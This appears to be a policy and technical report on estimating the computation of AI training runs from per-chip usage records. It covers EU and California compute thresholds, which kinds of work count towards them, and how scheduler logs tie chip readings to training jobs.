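# Estimating the computation of an AI training run from the usage records of individual chips

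## What are chip usage records, and why add them up?

A chip usage record is a log entry showing how much one computer chip worked during a stated interval, such as an hour. Data centres keep such logs to bill customers and catch failing hardware. The logs could also be useful in AI policy. Some laws and proposed international agreements apply only to AI models whose training took more than a threshold amount of computation. Adding up the records of the chips used for training is one way to estimate how much computation a model took.

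Each record covers one chip, but training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. To estimate the total computation, someone has to find every record from that training run and add them up, counting each one exactly once. Companies can do this for their own accounts. No regulator or inspector does it for AI chips at scale, and the hardware that would let an outsider trust the records exists only as designs.

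### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs. For this report, a neural network can be treated as a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the chips run a batch of data through the network to get a prediction (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with new batches of data for weeks. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, each of which counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. This report gives amounts of computation in FLOP and speeds in FLOP per second.

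Training a typical language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (word or piece of a word) in the training data, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act apply this rule to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

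A run nearly 1,400 times larger might use 30,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip achieving 4×10^14 FLOP per second. A single chip would need more than 8,000 years to do the same work, and a model of that class would not fit in its memory. Developers therefore divide the model and the data among many chips, which swap intermediate results over fast links throughout the run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number for leading developers even higher, at more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

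Each chip's counters record only the work done on that chip. The software that allocates chips may not treat a training run as a single unit either. It manages jobs, and a long run usually consists of many jobs because hardware fails and developers stop, adjust and restart. For legal purposes, a training run is all the computation that a law counts towards one model, however many jobs it took.

### What a record could contain

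Chip usage records have no standard format. A useful record would need at least the identity of the chip, the time interval covered, the amount of work done and a label that ties the work to a job. To convince anyone outside the data centre, the record also needs a digital signature, a code that shows which chip produced the data and that nobody has altered it since.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that Fleet Intelligence, the company's optional monitoring software, collects from a machine. The list is a fair guide to how much of a chip's usage record is available now. The middle column below gives the value of each field for one chip in the 30,000-chip run.

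| Field | One chip, one hour | Does Fleet Intelligence collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A serial number or other unique code | Yes |
| Interval | 14:00 to 15:00 on day 37 | Yes, as a series of readings over time |
| Work done | 1.44×10^18 FLOP, or the share of the hour in which the arithmetic units were busy | Busy share only |
| Job identifier | The label that the allocation software gave the job | Not on the list |
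| Signature | A code that only this chip could produce | For the chip's authenticity and configuration, not for its work |

The work done is the most awkward field to record, because thresholds are set in FLOP and the readings that operators routinely collect are not in FLOP. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for the tool operators use to read the counters on its chips, defines "tensor activity" as the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active, averaged over an interval. A reading of 20% for an hour could mean that a fifth of the chip worked for the whole hour or that the whole chip worked for 12 minutes. The total is the same either way, but the difference could matter a good deal to someone trying to tell one job from another.

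The share of time a chip is busy can also overstate how many operations it performs. In a demonstration from the same documentation, a test load ran on an A100 chip at about 253 trillion FLOP per second while tensor activity was about 93%. The European Commission takes 300 trillion FLOP per second as the A100's peak speed, and by that figure the chip ran at 84% of its peak. Treating tensor activity as a share of peak speed would therefore have overstated the number of operations by about a tenth.

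By default, the tool takes one reading per second, and an operator can shorten the interval to a tenth of a second. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another NVIDIA interface that calculates its metrics from continuously accumulating counters, so two readings capture all the activity between them, including short bursts. Users can retrieve the calculated metrics but not the raw counter values.

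### The basic sum

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training computation from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that theoretical maximum that the chips achieved. Utilisation is well below 100% in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes the gap between theoretical and achieved performance as large. The guidelines give the example of an image-generating model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is about 10^23 FLOP.

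If the number of chips changes during the run, the formula applies to each period in which the number was constant, and the results are then added. Usage records take this idea as far as it will go. Each record is a period of its own with one chip in it, and the total is

C = the sum, over all records, of interval × peak speed × utilisation

Where a record contains an actual count of operations, even the multiplication drops out and only the adding remains.

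Working record by record also avoids an error that can arise from multiplying averages when a cluster has mixed hardware. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 1×10^15 FLOP per second and run at 50% utilisation, and the other half have a peak of 2×10^15 and run at 25%. Every chip then achieves 5×10^14 FLOP per second, but multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives 5.6×10^14, which is an eighth too high.

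In the 30,000-chip run all chips achieve the same speed, which a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would reach at 40% utilisation. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

C = 30,000 × 8,640,000 × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.04×10^26 FLOP

With one record per chip per hour, the run produces 30,000 × 24 × 100 = 72 million records, a manageable file. One record per chip per second would produce about 259 billion.

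### Who could do the adding

The developer has by far the most information about a training run, but it also has the most to gain from a low figure. It knows which jobs went into the model and which it abandoned. It also knows the number of parameters and tokens, so it can check the total from the usage records against one calculated from the model's design.

Many developers rent some or all of their chips from a provider, the company that operates the hardware. Providers already hold much of the data needed for the sum. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they record for commercial reasons the types of chip, the chip-hours consumed, how the chips are networked, the power draw and the network traffic. A provider can total a developer's chip-hours without looking at the developer's code or data, but it has no records from the developer's own machines or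 from another provider's data centre.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from AI developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers do not include a way to measure a training run's computation directly. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

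An inspector under an international treaty, who is hypothetical for now, would have the hardest job, because the inspector could not assume that the operator, or the government behind it, was honest. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rivals who suspect each other of breaking a limit will be tempted to break it too, so the reports must be credible even to people who don't trust each other. The reports must also reveal as little as possible, because no developer wants a foreign inspector to read its trade secrets. Much of the appeal of usage records is that they list chips, hours and amounts of work without including training data or model parameters.

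### What exists in December 2026

Operators routinely monitor their chips, and Ansari rates the use of providers' billing records and related data for oversight as "currently deployable". But operators control their own readings. NVIDIA's tool requires administrator rights to access the counters, and an administrator can pause collection at any time, which leaves blank values in the log. Pausing has a legitimate use, because other NVIDIA software for analysing performance needs the same counters.

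Vendors have begun to offer more centralised monitoring. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced that it was developing opt-in software for monitoring whole fleets of GPUs. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Users install a small program on each machine, which streams readings to a service that NVIDIA runs. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also obtains signed evidence from the chip and sends it to NVIDIA for a daily check.

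The signed evidence shows that the chip is genuine and that its configuration is sound, but it does not include a record of usage. The busy-time readings travel separately, through software on the customer's own machine, and the chip does not sign them.

Chips that sign a measurement of their own work are still a proposal. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and describes three possible designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which draws down an allowance as the chip computes. Another places a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. The cheapest adapts counters that chips already have. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions,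 memory accesses and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers this design the weakest against someone determined to cheat. Ansari also cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this general kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

The chip legislation now before the US Congress would not fill the gap. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as an anti-smuggling measure that would require advanced chips to be tracked, whether through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. In November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the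 Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three such bills, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the text of the package could appear within days. The Act is not yet law. Tracking a chip's location would not show how much work it did, though a reliable register of locations would help an inspector notice whose records had not arrived.

### What must be settled before the sum means anything

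Adding 72 million numbers is trivial. Deciding which numbers to add is not, and the example leaves little room for mistakes. Its total is less than 4% above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. Four matters need an answer first:

- What counts as training? The chips may also have generated artificial training data or tested the finished model, and a rule has to include or exclude each kind of work.
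- Which records belong to the run? The 72 million sit in the same logs as records from other jobs, and a busy chip looks much alike whichever model it is training. Job identifiers help, provided that somebody attached them and did so honestly.
- Does any computation appear twice? If the developer and the provider each hand over records for the same 30,000 chips, a careless sum gives 2.07×10^26 FLOP.
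- What is missing? Some chips may be unmetered, meaning that their records never reach whoever is adding. If that were true of just 1,100 of the 30,000, the total would come out below 10^26.

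## Which computation belongs to a training run?

Suppose a chip spends an hour running a finished language model, and its usage record shows 10^18 FLOP. If the developer trains a new model on the output text and keeps the text private, the European Commission counts that computation towards the new model. It does not count the computation if the developer publishes the text, or if the text was a set of answers to a safety test. The usage record would look the same in all three cases because the chip did the same arithmetic.

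A training run has no physical boundary that a chip could detect. Legislators and regulators decide which computation belongs to a run, and so far they have drawn the boundary in different places and described it in very different amounts of detail.

### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 30,000-chip run would exceed this threshold after about ten days. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

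Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the figure. The Commission can change it, and must do so when technology makes it out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

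California's threshold is ten times higher. Its law SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The word "integer" matters for record-keeping because chips can do some of a neural network's arithmetic in whole numbers, which a counter that logged only floating-point operations would miss. The strictest duties apply only to developers that also have at least $500 million in revenue.

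New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition that also covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. The Center for Data Innovation notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's language.

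The federal government has revoked the 2023 executive order, and House members have proposed legislation. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a House bill on the oversight of frontier models that was still pending in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that two House members released in June and that would override state AI laws for three years.

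These numbers may change again. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's definitions need changing (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would therefore be better for a system that adds up usage records to keep the records themselves, and not just whether a run crossed one threshold.

The European Commission also expects developers to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts, and so before any chip has recorded its usage, because they plan and reserve their chips in advance. If the estimate is over 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins. If it is under, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected computation during and after training in case the total exceeds the threshold. Usage records could do little to improve the initial estimate, but they are well suited to this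 later tracking.

### The Commission's list

California's definition lists the stages of training that count but doesn't address borderline cases. The European Commission went into much more detail in an annex to the guidelines it published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but it describes the content of the July 2025 text, which the Commission still offered for download in late August 2026.

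The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Under its guidance, computation that directly contributes to a parameter update always counts. The table applies this guidance to the kinds of work the annex names. Its last column assumes that the record includes a job identifier.

| Kind of work | Counted towards 10^25? | Could a usage record tell? |
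|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run on a large body of data) and fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) | Yes | Yes, if the job identifier is honest |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples thrown away | Yes | No, it looks like serving customers |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No, publication leaves no trace on the chip |
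| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No | Only if they ran as separate, labelled jobs |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No | No, the outcome comes after the record |
| Training a larger "parent" model for the new one to imitate | No | Yes, if it was a separate, labelled job |
| Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers | No | Yes, if it was a separate, labelled job |
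| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | No, it is mixed with counted work |

The annex also brings in the computation behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into the model, for instance by merging two models.

Some of these distinctions are easy to defend. An evaluation measures how good a model is without improving it. Research that produces a more efficient training method does lead to better models, but it does so through what people learned, and the Commission excludes computation that helps only in that way. Including it would be very hard, because a technique discovered in 2024 might be in every model the company has trained since, and there is no sensible way to divide the research computation among them.

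Synthetic data is a harder case. The Commission counts the computation used to generate every sample, including those the developer discards, because the developer had to generate them all to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, none of that computation counts. In both cases, chips produced text that no model trained on. The difference is whether the developer kept anything from the same batch, and a developer could describe much ordinary filtering either way.

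The treatment of parent models has larger consequences. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then trains a small one to imitate it. The parent's training does not count towards the small model's total, although most of the small model's abilities may come from it. If the parent generated private training text for the small model, the computation used to generate that text counts, because the text is synthetic data. But generating text takes far less computation than training, so the small model could easily stay under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The large model would still be above that threshold, if the Act applied to it at all.

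The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. It excludes smaller trial runs before that date and treats everything the developer does to the model afterwards, even after release, as development of the same model. An inspector could use the date as a rough filter on the records, because the start of a run on tens of thousands of chips is easy to spot. The date would not be enough alone, since a developer may generate synthetic data months before the large run, and the computation used to generate that data counts regardless of when it took place.

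### Recomputed activations

A chip's own count and the legal count differ most systematically in the last row of the table. During the forward pass, a network produces many intermediate results, called activations. The backward pass uses them again, and in a large model they can take up more memory than the chips have to spare. Developers therefore often discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass.

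Repeating the calculation costs time and saves memory, and it has no effect on what the model learns. If the developer recomputes everything, the usual six FLOP per parameter per token grow by a second forward pass:

2 + 2 + 4 = 8 FLOP per parameter per token, of which 6 count

The chips thus do a third more work than the Commission counts. A run that the chips logged at 1.2×10^25 FLOP would have a legal total of 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Developers can recompute only some of the activations, so the right deduction can be anything from zero to a quarter of the logged work.

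An outsider cannot make that correction from the usage records. Counted and uncounted operations alternate on the same chip, within the same job, many times a minute, and a repeated forward pass consists of the same multiplications as the original. The outsider would also need to know how the developer had configured the training software. The alternative is to calculate from the number of parameters and tokens, which leaves out recomputation because the formula has no term for it.

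The two methods that the Commission allows can therefore give different totals. Multiplying parameters by tokens excludes recomputation, while multiplying chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation may include it, depending on how the developer measured utilisation. The question is also open in California, where a literal reader of SB 53 would count an operation each time a chip performs it.

### Where the outside experts drew the line

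*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), advised the Commission to count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, and to allow exclusions only under clear criteria. The views in the study are the experts' own.

This gives the same result as the Commission's rule for most of the list. Pre-training and fine-tuning count because they update the model's parameters. An evaluation doesn't count because it updates no parameters, and a parent model's training doesn't count because it updates only the parent's.

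The experts' criterion and the Commission's differ on synthetic data. Generating text takes only forward passes, which do not change any parameters. A strict reading of the experts' criterion therefore excludes the generation and counts only the training on that text, which does change parameters. The Commission counts both as long as the text stays private.

The difference can decide the outcome. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training comes to

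6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP

Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and that the developer picked them as the best tenth of 20 trillion tokens written by another model of the same size. Writing takes only forward passes, so it comes to

2 × 10^11 × 2×10^13 = 4×10^24 FLOP

If only parameter updates count, the total is 9×10^24 and the model is under the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.3×10^25 and the model is over the threshold. The discarded samples account for the model being over, because counting the generation of only the samples the developer kept would give 9.4×10^24. If the developer had published the data set, the total under the Commission's rule would also be 9×10^24.

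The case for the Commission's rule is that a threshold on computation is supposed to track capability. Developers can now make models more capable by generating and filtering data, so a total that left out the computation this takes would become less informative as the practice grew. Erben and colleagues list synthetic data among the developments that have weakened the link between pre-training computation and what a model can do. Others include self-play, in which a system learns from its own attempts, and extra computation when the model is used.

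The narrower criterion has the advantage that it can be checked. Updating the parameters of a large model keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, under one developer's control. Generating training text can be done on a few machines at a time, in another building or at another company, long before anyone has decided which model will use the text. That may be manageable for a regulator with full access to a developer's files, but an inspector with only usage records would find it close to impossible to calculate the Commission's total without the developer's help.

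The Commission uses both definitions. Apart from the 10^25 threshold, it treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, which is nearly the experts' wording. The model in the example therefore has two official totals, 9×10^24 FLOP under this narrower definition and 1.3×10^25 FLOP under the broader one. Records from its chips would need enough labels to calculate both.

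### Work lost in a crash

The Commission's list does not mention crashes, although every long run has them. Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, at regular intervals. When a chip or a cable fails, the run stops, the software loads the last checkpoint, and the chips repeat the work they had done since it was saved. Developers also sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose when training becomes unstable.

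Suppose the 30,000-chip run saves a checkpoint every hour and fails twice a day. Each failure destroys half an hour of work on average. Over 100 days, that adds up to 100 hours out of 2,400, or about 4%. Excluding the lost work lowers the logged total from 1.04×10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, to 9.9×10^25, which is below it.

The two halves of the Commission's rule give different answers on whether lost work counts. The lost steps updated parameters, which the rule always counts, but the crash erased those updates, so they contributed nothing to the capabilities of the released model. Excluding the lost work seems the better reading, and the experts' criterion supports it by referring to deployed models. In California, the phrase "original training run" would more naturally include everything the chips did during the run, wasted or not. In practice, a developer that estimates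 its total from chip-hours will include the lost work because the chips were running, and 4% is well within the error that the Commission tolerates.

After a crash, usage records would show thousands of chips falling idle together and resuming work some minutes later, often under a new job identifier. They would not show the point from which the new job started. The developer's training log does, because it numbers the steps, and if some steps appear twice, the first pass through them was lost work. Even without that log, an inspector who knew how often the developer saved checkpoints could set an upper limit on the lost work, because a crash normally destroys no more than was done since the last checkpoint.

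### Abandoned branches

A developer halfway through a run may copy the checkpoint and train the two copies on different data, for example one with more code and the other with more mathematics. After a week, the developer compares the results and keeps only one branch.

The week of training before the split clearly counts toward the surviving model. The dropped branch looks like the exploratory research that the Commission excludes, since it contributed only the knowledge that the other branch was better. But training ten branches and keeping the best also resembles the Commission's example of sampling, where the 90 rejected samples count because the selection required them. The annex does not settle which comparison is right, and the answer could change the total severalfold if branching started early. If the developer excludes the dropped branch but later averages its parameters into the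 final model, it has to add that branch's computation back, because the annex counts the training behind merged parameters.

No record made at the time could show which branch would lead to the finished model, because the developer had not yet chosen and both branches ran on the same kind of chip, at the same speed, from the same starting point. Job identifiers would separate the two branches, but finding out which one was kept requires tracing the finished model back through its checkpoints to the jobs that produced them. A cautious regulator could count every branch until the developer showed that it had dropped one, which would at least put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence.

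### Answers generated during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Developers often split this work between two groups of chips. One group generates the answers using a recent copy of the model, and the other computes the updates and periodically sends out a new copy.

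In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers and others use those answers to compute updates to the model's parameters. Computing the updates counts under every rule, but generating the answers is a less clear case because it doesn't change any parameters. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the total without specifying which of its steps count. The Commission's annex doesn't mention the answers either, but they fit its description of private synthetic data almost exactly. Its general rule also supports counting them, since the model would have nothing to learn from without them. Under that reading, answers that the developer discards count as well. Under the experts' criterion, whether the answers count depends on how strictly one reads the word "directly".

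Generating the answers used in training can take a large share of a run's computation. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if the developer trains on every answer, generation makes up about a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only one answer in four, generation takes about eight FLOP per parameter for every six of training, and an estimate that counts only the chips that update parameters would miss more than half of the run's computation.

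Scoring the answers raises a smaller version of the same problem. The Commission excludes the computation used to train a reward model. It does not mention the computation used to run one over millions of answers, which should probably count under the general rule.

Usage records might well distinguish chips that train the model from chips that write answers for training, because writing text one token at a time tends to keep the arithmetic units much less busy than training does. The records would be far less help in distinguishing chips that write answers for training from chips that write answers for paying customers. Both groups do the same kind of work, possibly with the same model, and a developer can move a chip between them within the hour. Only a label from the allocation software, or traffic between the answer-writing chips and the chips that train the model, would connect the answers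 to the run.

### How much stays outside the sum

These exclusions matter because the final run accounts for only part of the computation a developer's chips perform. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final training run. For the 30,000-chip run, this would mean a total of 1.2×10^26 to 4.1×10^26 FLOP, with between a sixth and three quarters of it outside the final run.

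That estimate describes models from before 2024, and the ratio may have grown since. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the final training runs of released models accounted for less than half of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development that year, so the ratio across the whole company was above two. The comparison is loose because it is in dollars and includes the training of models that OpenAI had not released.

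Experiments account for much of the difference, and the Commission leaves them out. An inspector who added up every record from a developer's data centres could therefore overestimate a run's computation several times over, even after excluding the chips that serve customers. The total is still useful as an upper bound. If all the chips together did less than 10^25 FLOP, no model trained on them alone can have exceeded that threshold, and there is no need to work out which records belong to which run. For the leading developers, the total is far above every threshold, so someone has to sort the records by run.

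## How are thousands of chip records tied to one job?

Data centres already do part of this sorting. The software that allocates chips logs which job had which chips and when, and monitoring software logs the readings from each chip's counters. The counter readings don't include a job identifier, but matching the two logs by chip and time adds one.

### From a chip's counters to a job's total

Slurm and Kubernetes are two common programs for allocating chips. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, holds users' jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough servers are free. According to SchedMD's manual page *sacct*, Slurm's accounting command can report a job's identification number, name, account, servers, start and end times, and number of restarts.

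Kubernetes allocates chips to pods, which are small groups of programs that run together on one server. According to the *Device Plugins* page of Kubernetes' official documentation, monitoring software can list the pods running on a server and identify the chips allocated to each pod. A training job on thousands of servers may appear as thousands of pods, so someone also has to group the pods by job.

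Another NVIDIA tool, described in *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, can supply the job identifiers missing from Fleet Intelligence. By default, it collects each chip's tensor activity and a unique code for the chip. It can add the pod name on a Kubernetes cluster. On a Slurm cluster it can add a job label, but only if the operator supplies files that match chips to jobs. Maret (2024), in *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job?*, asked other Slurm users for examples and learned that administrators have to create these files themselves. AMD's *Slurm integration* describes a similar arrangement for AMD chips, with job labels off by default.

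Princeton University's *GPU Job Statistics* describes a working system for tying chip records to jobs. Slurm, the job scheduler, runs one script when a job starts and another when it ends. These scripts maintain a small file for each chip with the job and user numbers. The monitoring program reads this file along with the chip's counters, so it can match each reading to a job immediately.

The table shows a made-up example from the 30,000-chip run. At 14:20 the server containing chip B7 fails and the whole run stops. Slurm takes chip C3 from a less urgent job to replace B7, and the run restarts at 14:30. The first three columns are the monitoring log before the join, and the last two come from the allocation log.

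| Chip | Interval | Tensor activity | Job | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14:10–14:20 | 44% | 7001 | Language model |
| B7 | 14:10–14:20 | 44% | 7001 | Language model |
| C3 | 14:10–14:20 | 31% | 6650 | Speech research |
| A1 | 14:20–14:30 | 0% | None | None |
| A1 | 14:30–14:40 | 44% | 7002 | Language model |
| B7 | 14:30–14:40 | No reading | None | None |
| C3 | 14:30–14:40 | 44% | 7002 | Language model |

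Suppose that 44% tensor activity corresponds to 4×10^14 FLOP per second. Each ten-minute reading at that level then represents

4×10^14 × 600 = 2.4×10^17 FLOP

The total for job 7001 is the sum of all its readings. The total for the run is the sum of the totals for jobs 7001, 7002 and every other job that trained the same model. It excludes C3's first reading because that reading belongs to the speech researchers.

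Matching chip records to a job can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Princeton warns that a server may number its chips in two different ways. If Slurm uses one numbering and the monitoring program uses the other, a job on one chip is assigned a neighbouring chip's readings. Slurm's accounting log can also omit how many chips a job used on each server. Wickham (2020), in *Unable to determine GPU allocations per node from accounting records*, reported this problem for a test job that received 100 GPUs on 19 servers.

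Neither problem matters much for a large training run, which normally uses whole servers. If all eight chips in a server belong to the same job, mixing them up does not change the job's total. Slurm can record whether a job had exclusive use of its servers, so an inspector could check this. Jobs that share a single chip are harder to handle, and Princeton says its method is unsuitable for them.

### Why one run has so many jobs

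Jobs 7001 and 7002 are parts of one training run that was interrupted when a server broke. Large runs are often interrupted this way. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts 466 interruptions during 54 days of that training, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of them, for example to update software or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work.

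*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight chips to a server, the 30,000-chip run would have about nine interruptions a day, well above the two assumed earlier. Meta still lost only 3 to 5% of its GPU time, so frequent failures don't necessarily waste much computation.

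Hardware also fails in smaller runs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. The developers kept four spare servers, swapped one in when a server failed, and relaunched the job from the latest checkpoint.

Whether a restart creates a new job identifier depends on how the operator has set up the software. The developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, had to submit a new job by hand after each error (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta research clusters where Slurm automatically requeues a job under its old number if a hardware check ends it. Jobs on these clusters can last at most seven days, so a 100-day run would need at least 15 jobs even if nothing failed.

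Developers also divide training into phases. Meta trained Llama 3 405B first on ordinary text, then on much longer documents, and finally on a small amount of data while reducing the size of each adjustment to the model to zero. It then ran six rounds of further training, each with two kinds of update. That makes 15 pieces of training, not counting restarts. A developer may well launch each piece as a separate job, with its own settings and a different number of chips.

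Kokolis and colleagues use the term "job run" for one or more Slurm jobs that belong to the same training task. These jobs may have different identifiers. The researchers used job runs to measure how much of a task's time went into useful progress, but adding up a training run's computation requires the same kind of grouping.

### When one identifier covers several attempts

Reusing a job's number after a restart makes its records easier to group but creates another way to undercount computation. By default, Slurm's accounting command shows only the latest attempt under each number. SchedMD's *Node used for job not reflected in sacct* describes a job that started on one server and restarted on another. The default report listed only the second server, and the first appeared only after the user asked for duplicate records.

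The default report could leave out most of a long run. Suppose the 30,000-chip run kept one job number through two crashes a day for 100 days. The report would cover only the time since the last crash, perhaps half a day, so an inspector who relied on it would miss 99.5% of the computation. This could happen by accident, since the command is the standard way to look up a job.

Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and returned to the queue 35 times. Because the job had high priority, its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times. One unreliable server can therefore scatter the records of many unrelated jobs.

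Slurm job numbers are not unique, because the numbering starts again after reaching its maximum. Slurm also assigns a second identifier, the SLUID, which is unique across the accounting system and changes each time a job restarts. A careful inspector would ask for the records of every attempt, distinguish the attempts by SLUID, and use the job number only as a clue that they belong together. If the monitoring program adds the job number to each reading as it is taken, as at Princeton, its log keeps the readings from earlier attempts even when Slurm's default report omits those attempts.

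### Putting the pieces back together

The best evidence that two jobs belong to the same run is a shared checkpoint. If job 7001 saved a checkpoint at step 48,000 and job 7002 loaded it, the second job continued the first one's training. This holds even if the jobs have different names or ran months apart. Shared checkpoints also connect the phases of training, since each phase normally starts from a checkpoint saved in the previous one.

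Slurm's accounting records have no field for the checkpoint a job loaded, but its location may appear in the launch command, which the records include, or in the full launch script, which an operator can configure Slurm to store. Otherwise, the evidence is in the developer's training logs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) used such logs to reconstruct two training runs from each submission's start time, end time, and first and last training steps. If one submission ends at step 48,200 and the next begins at step 48,000, the second probably continues the first, repeating 200 steps.

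Job names and accounts are quicker to check but are weaker evidence that records belong together. Developers often give related jobs similar names, but they can call a job anything. An account shows who was responsible for the work, but a company may train several models under one account.

Timing can help show that two jobs belong to the same training run. Suppose a job on 30,000 chips stops, and ten minutes later another job starts on 29,992 of the same chips plus eight new ones. The obvious explanation is that a server failed and the run continued on a spare. An outsider could conclude this without any names, but the conclusion would be much weaker if the second job started a month later on different chips.

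An inspector would not have to examine every job this closely. More than 90% of the jobs on Meta's research clusters used less than one server, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the GPU time. An inspector who started with the largest jobs would quickly account for most of the computation. Small jobs would still matter if a developer had deliberately divided its work among them.

An administrative rule could avoid much of the work of figuring out which jobs belong to the same training run. Each run would have its own identifier, which the developer would attach to every job from the first day of pre-training to the last round of fine-tuning. Slurm already has a comment field and a free-form grouping key that could hold the identifier. This would take almost no effort, but it would work only if the developer and the operator used the identifier honestly.

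### If the operator writes false labels

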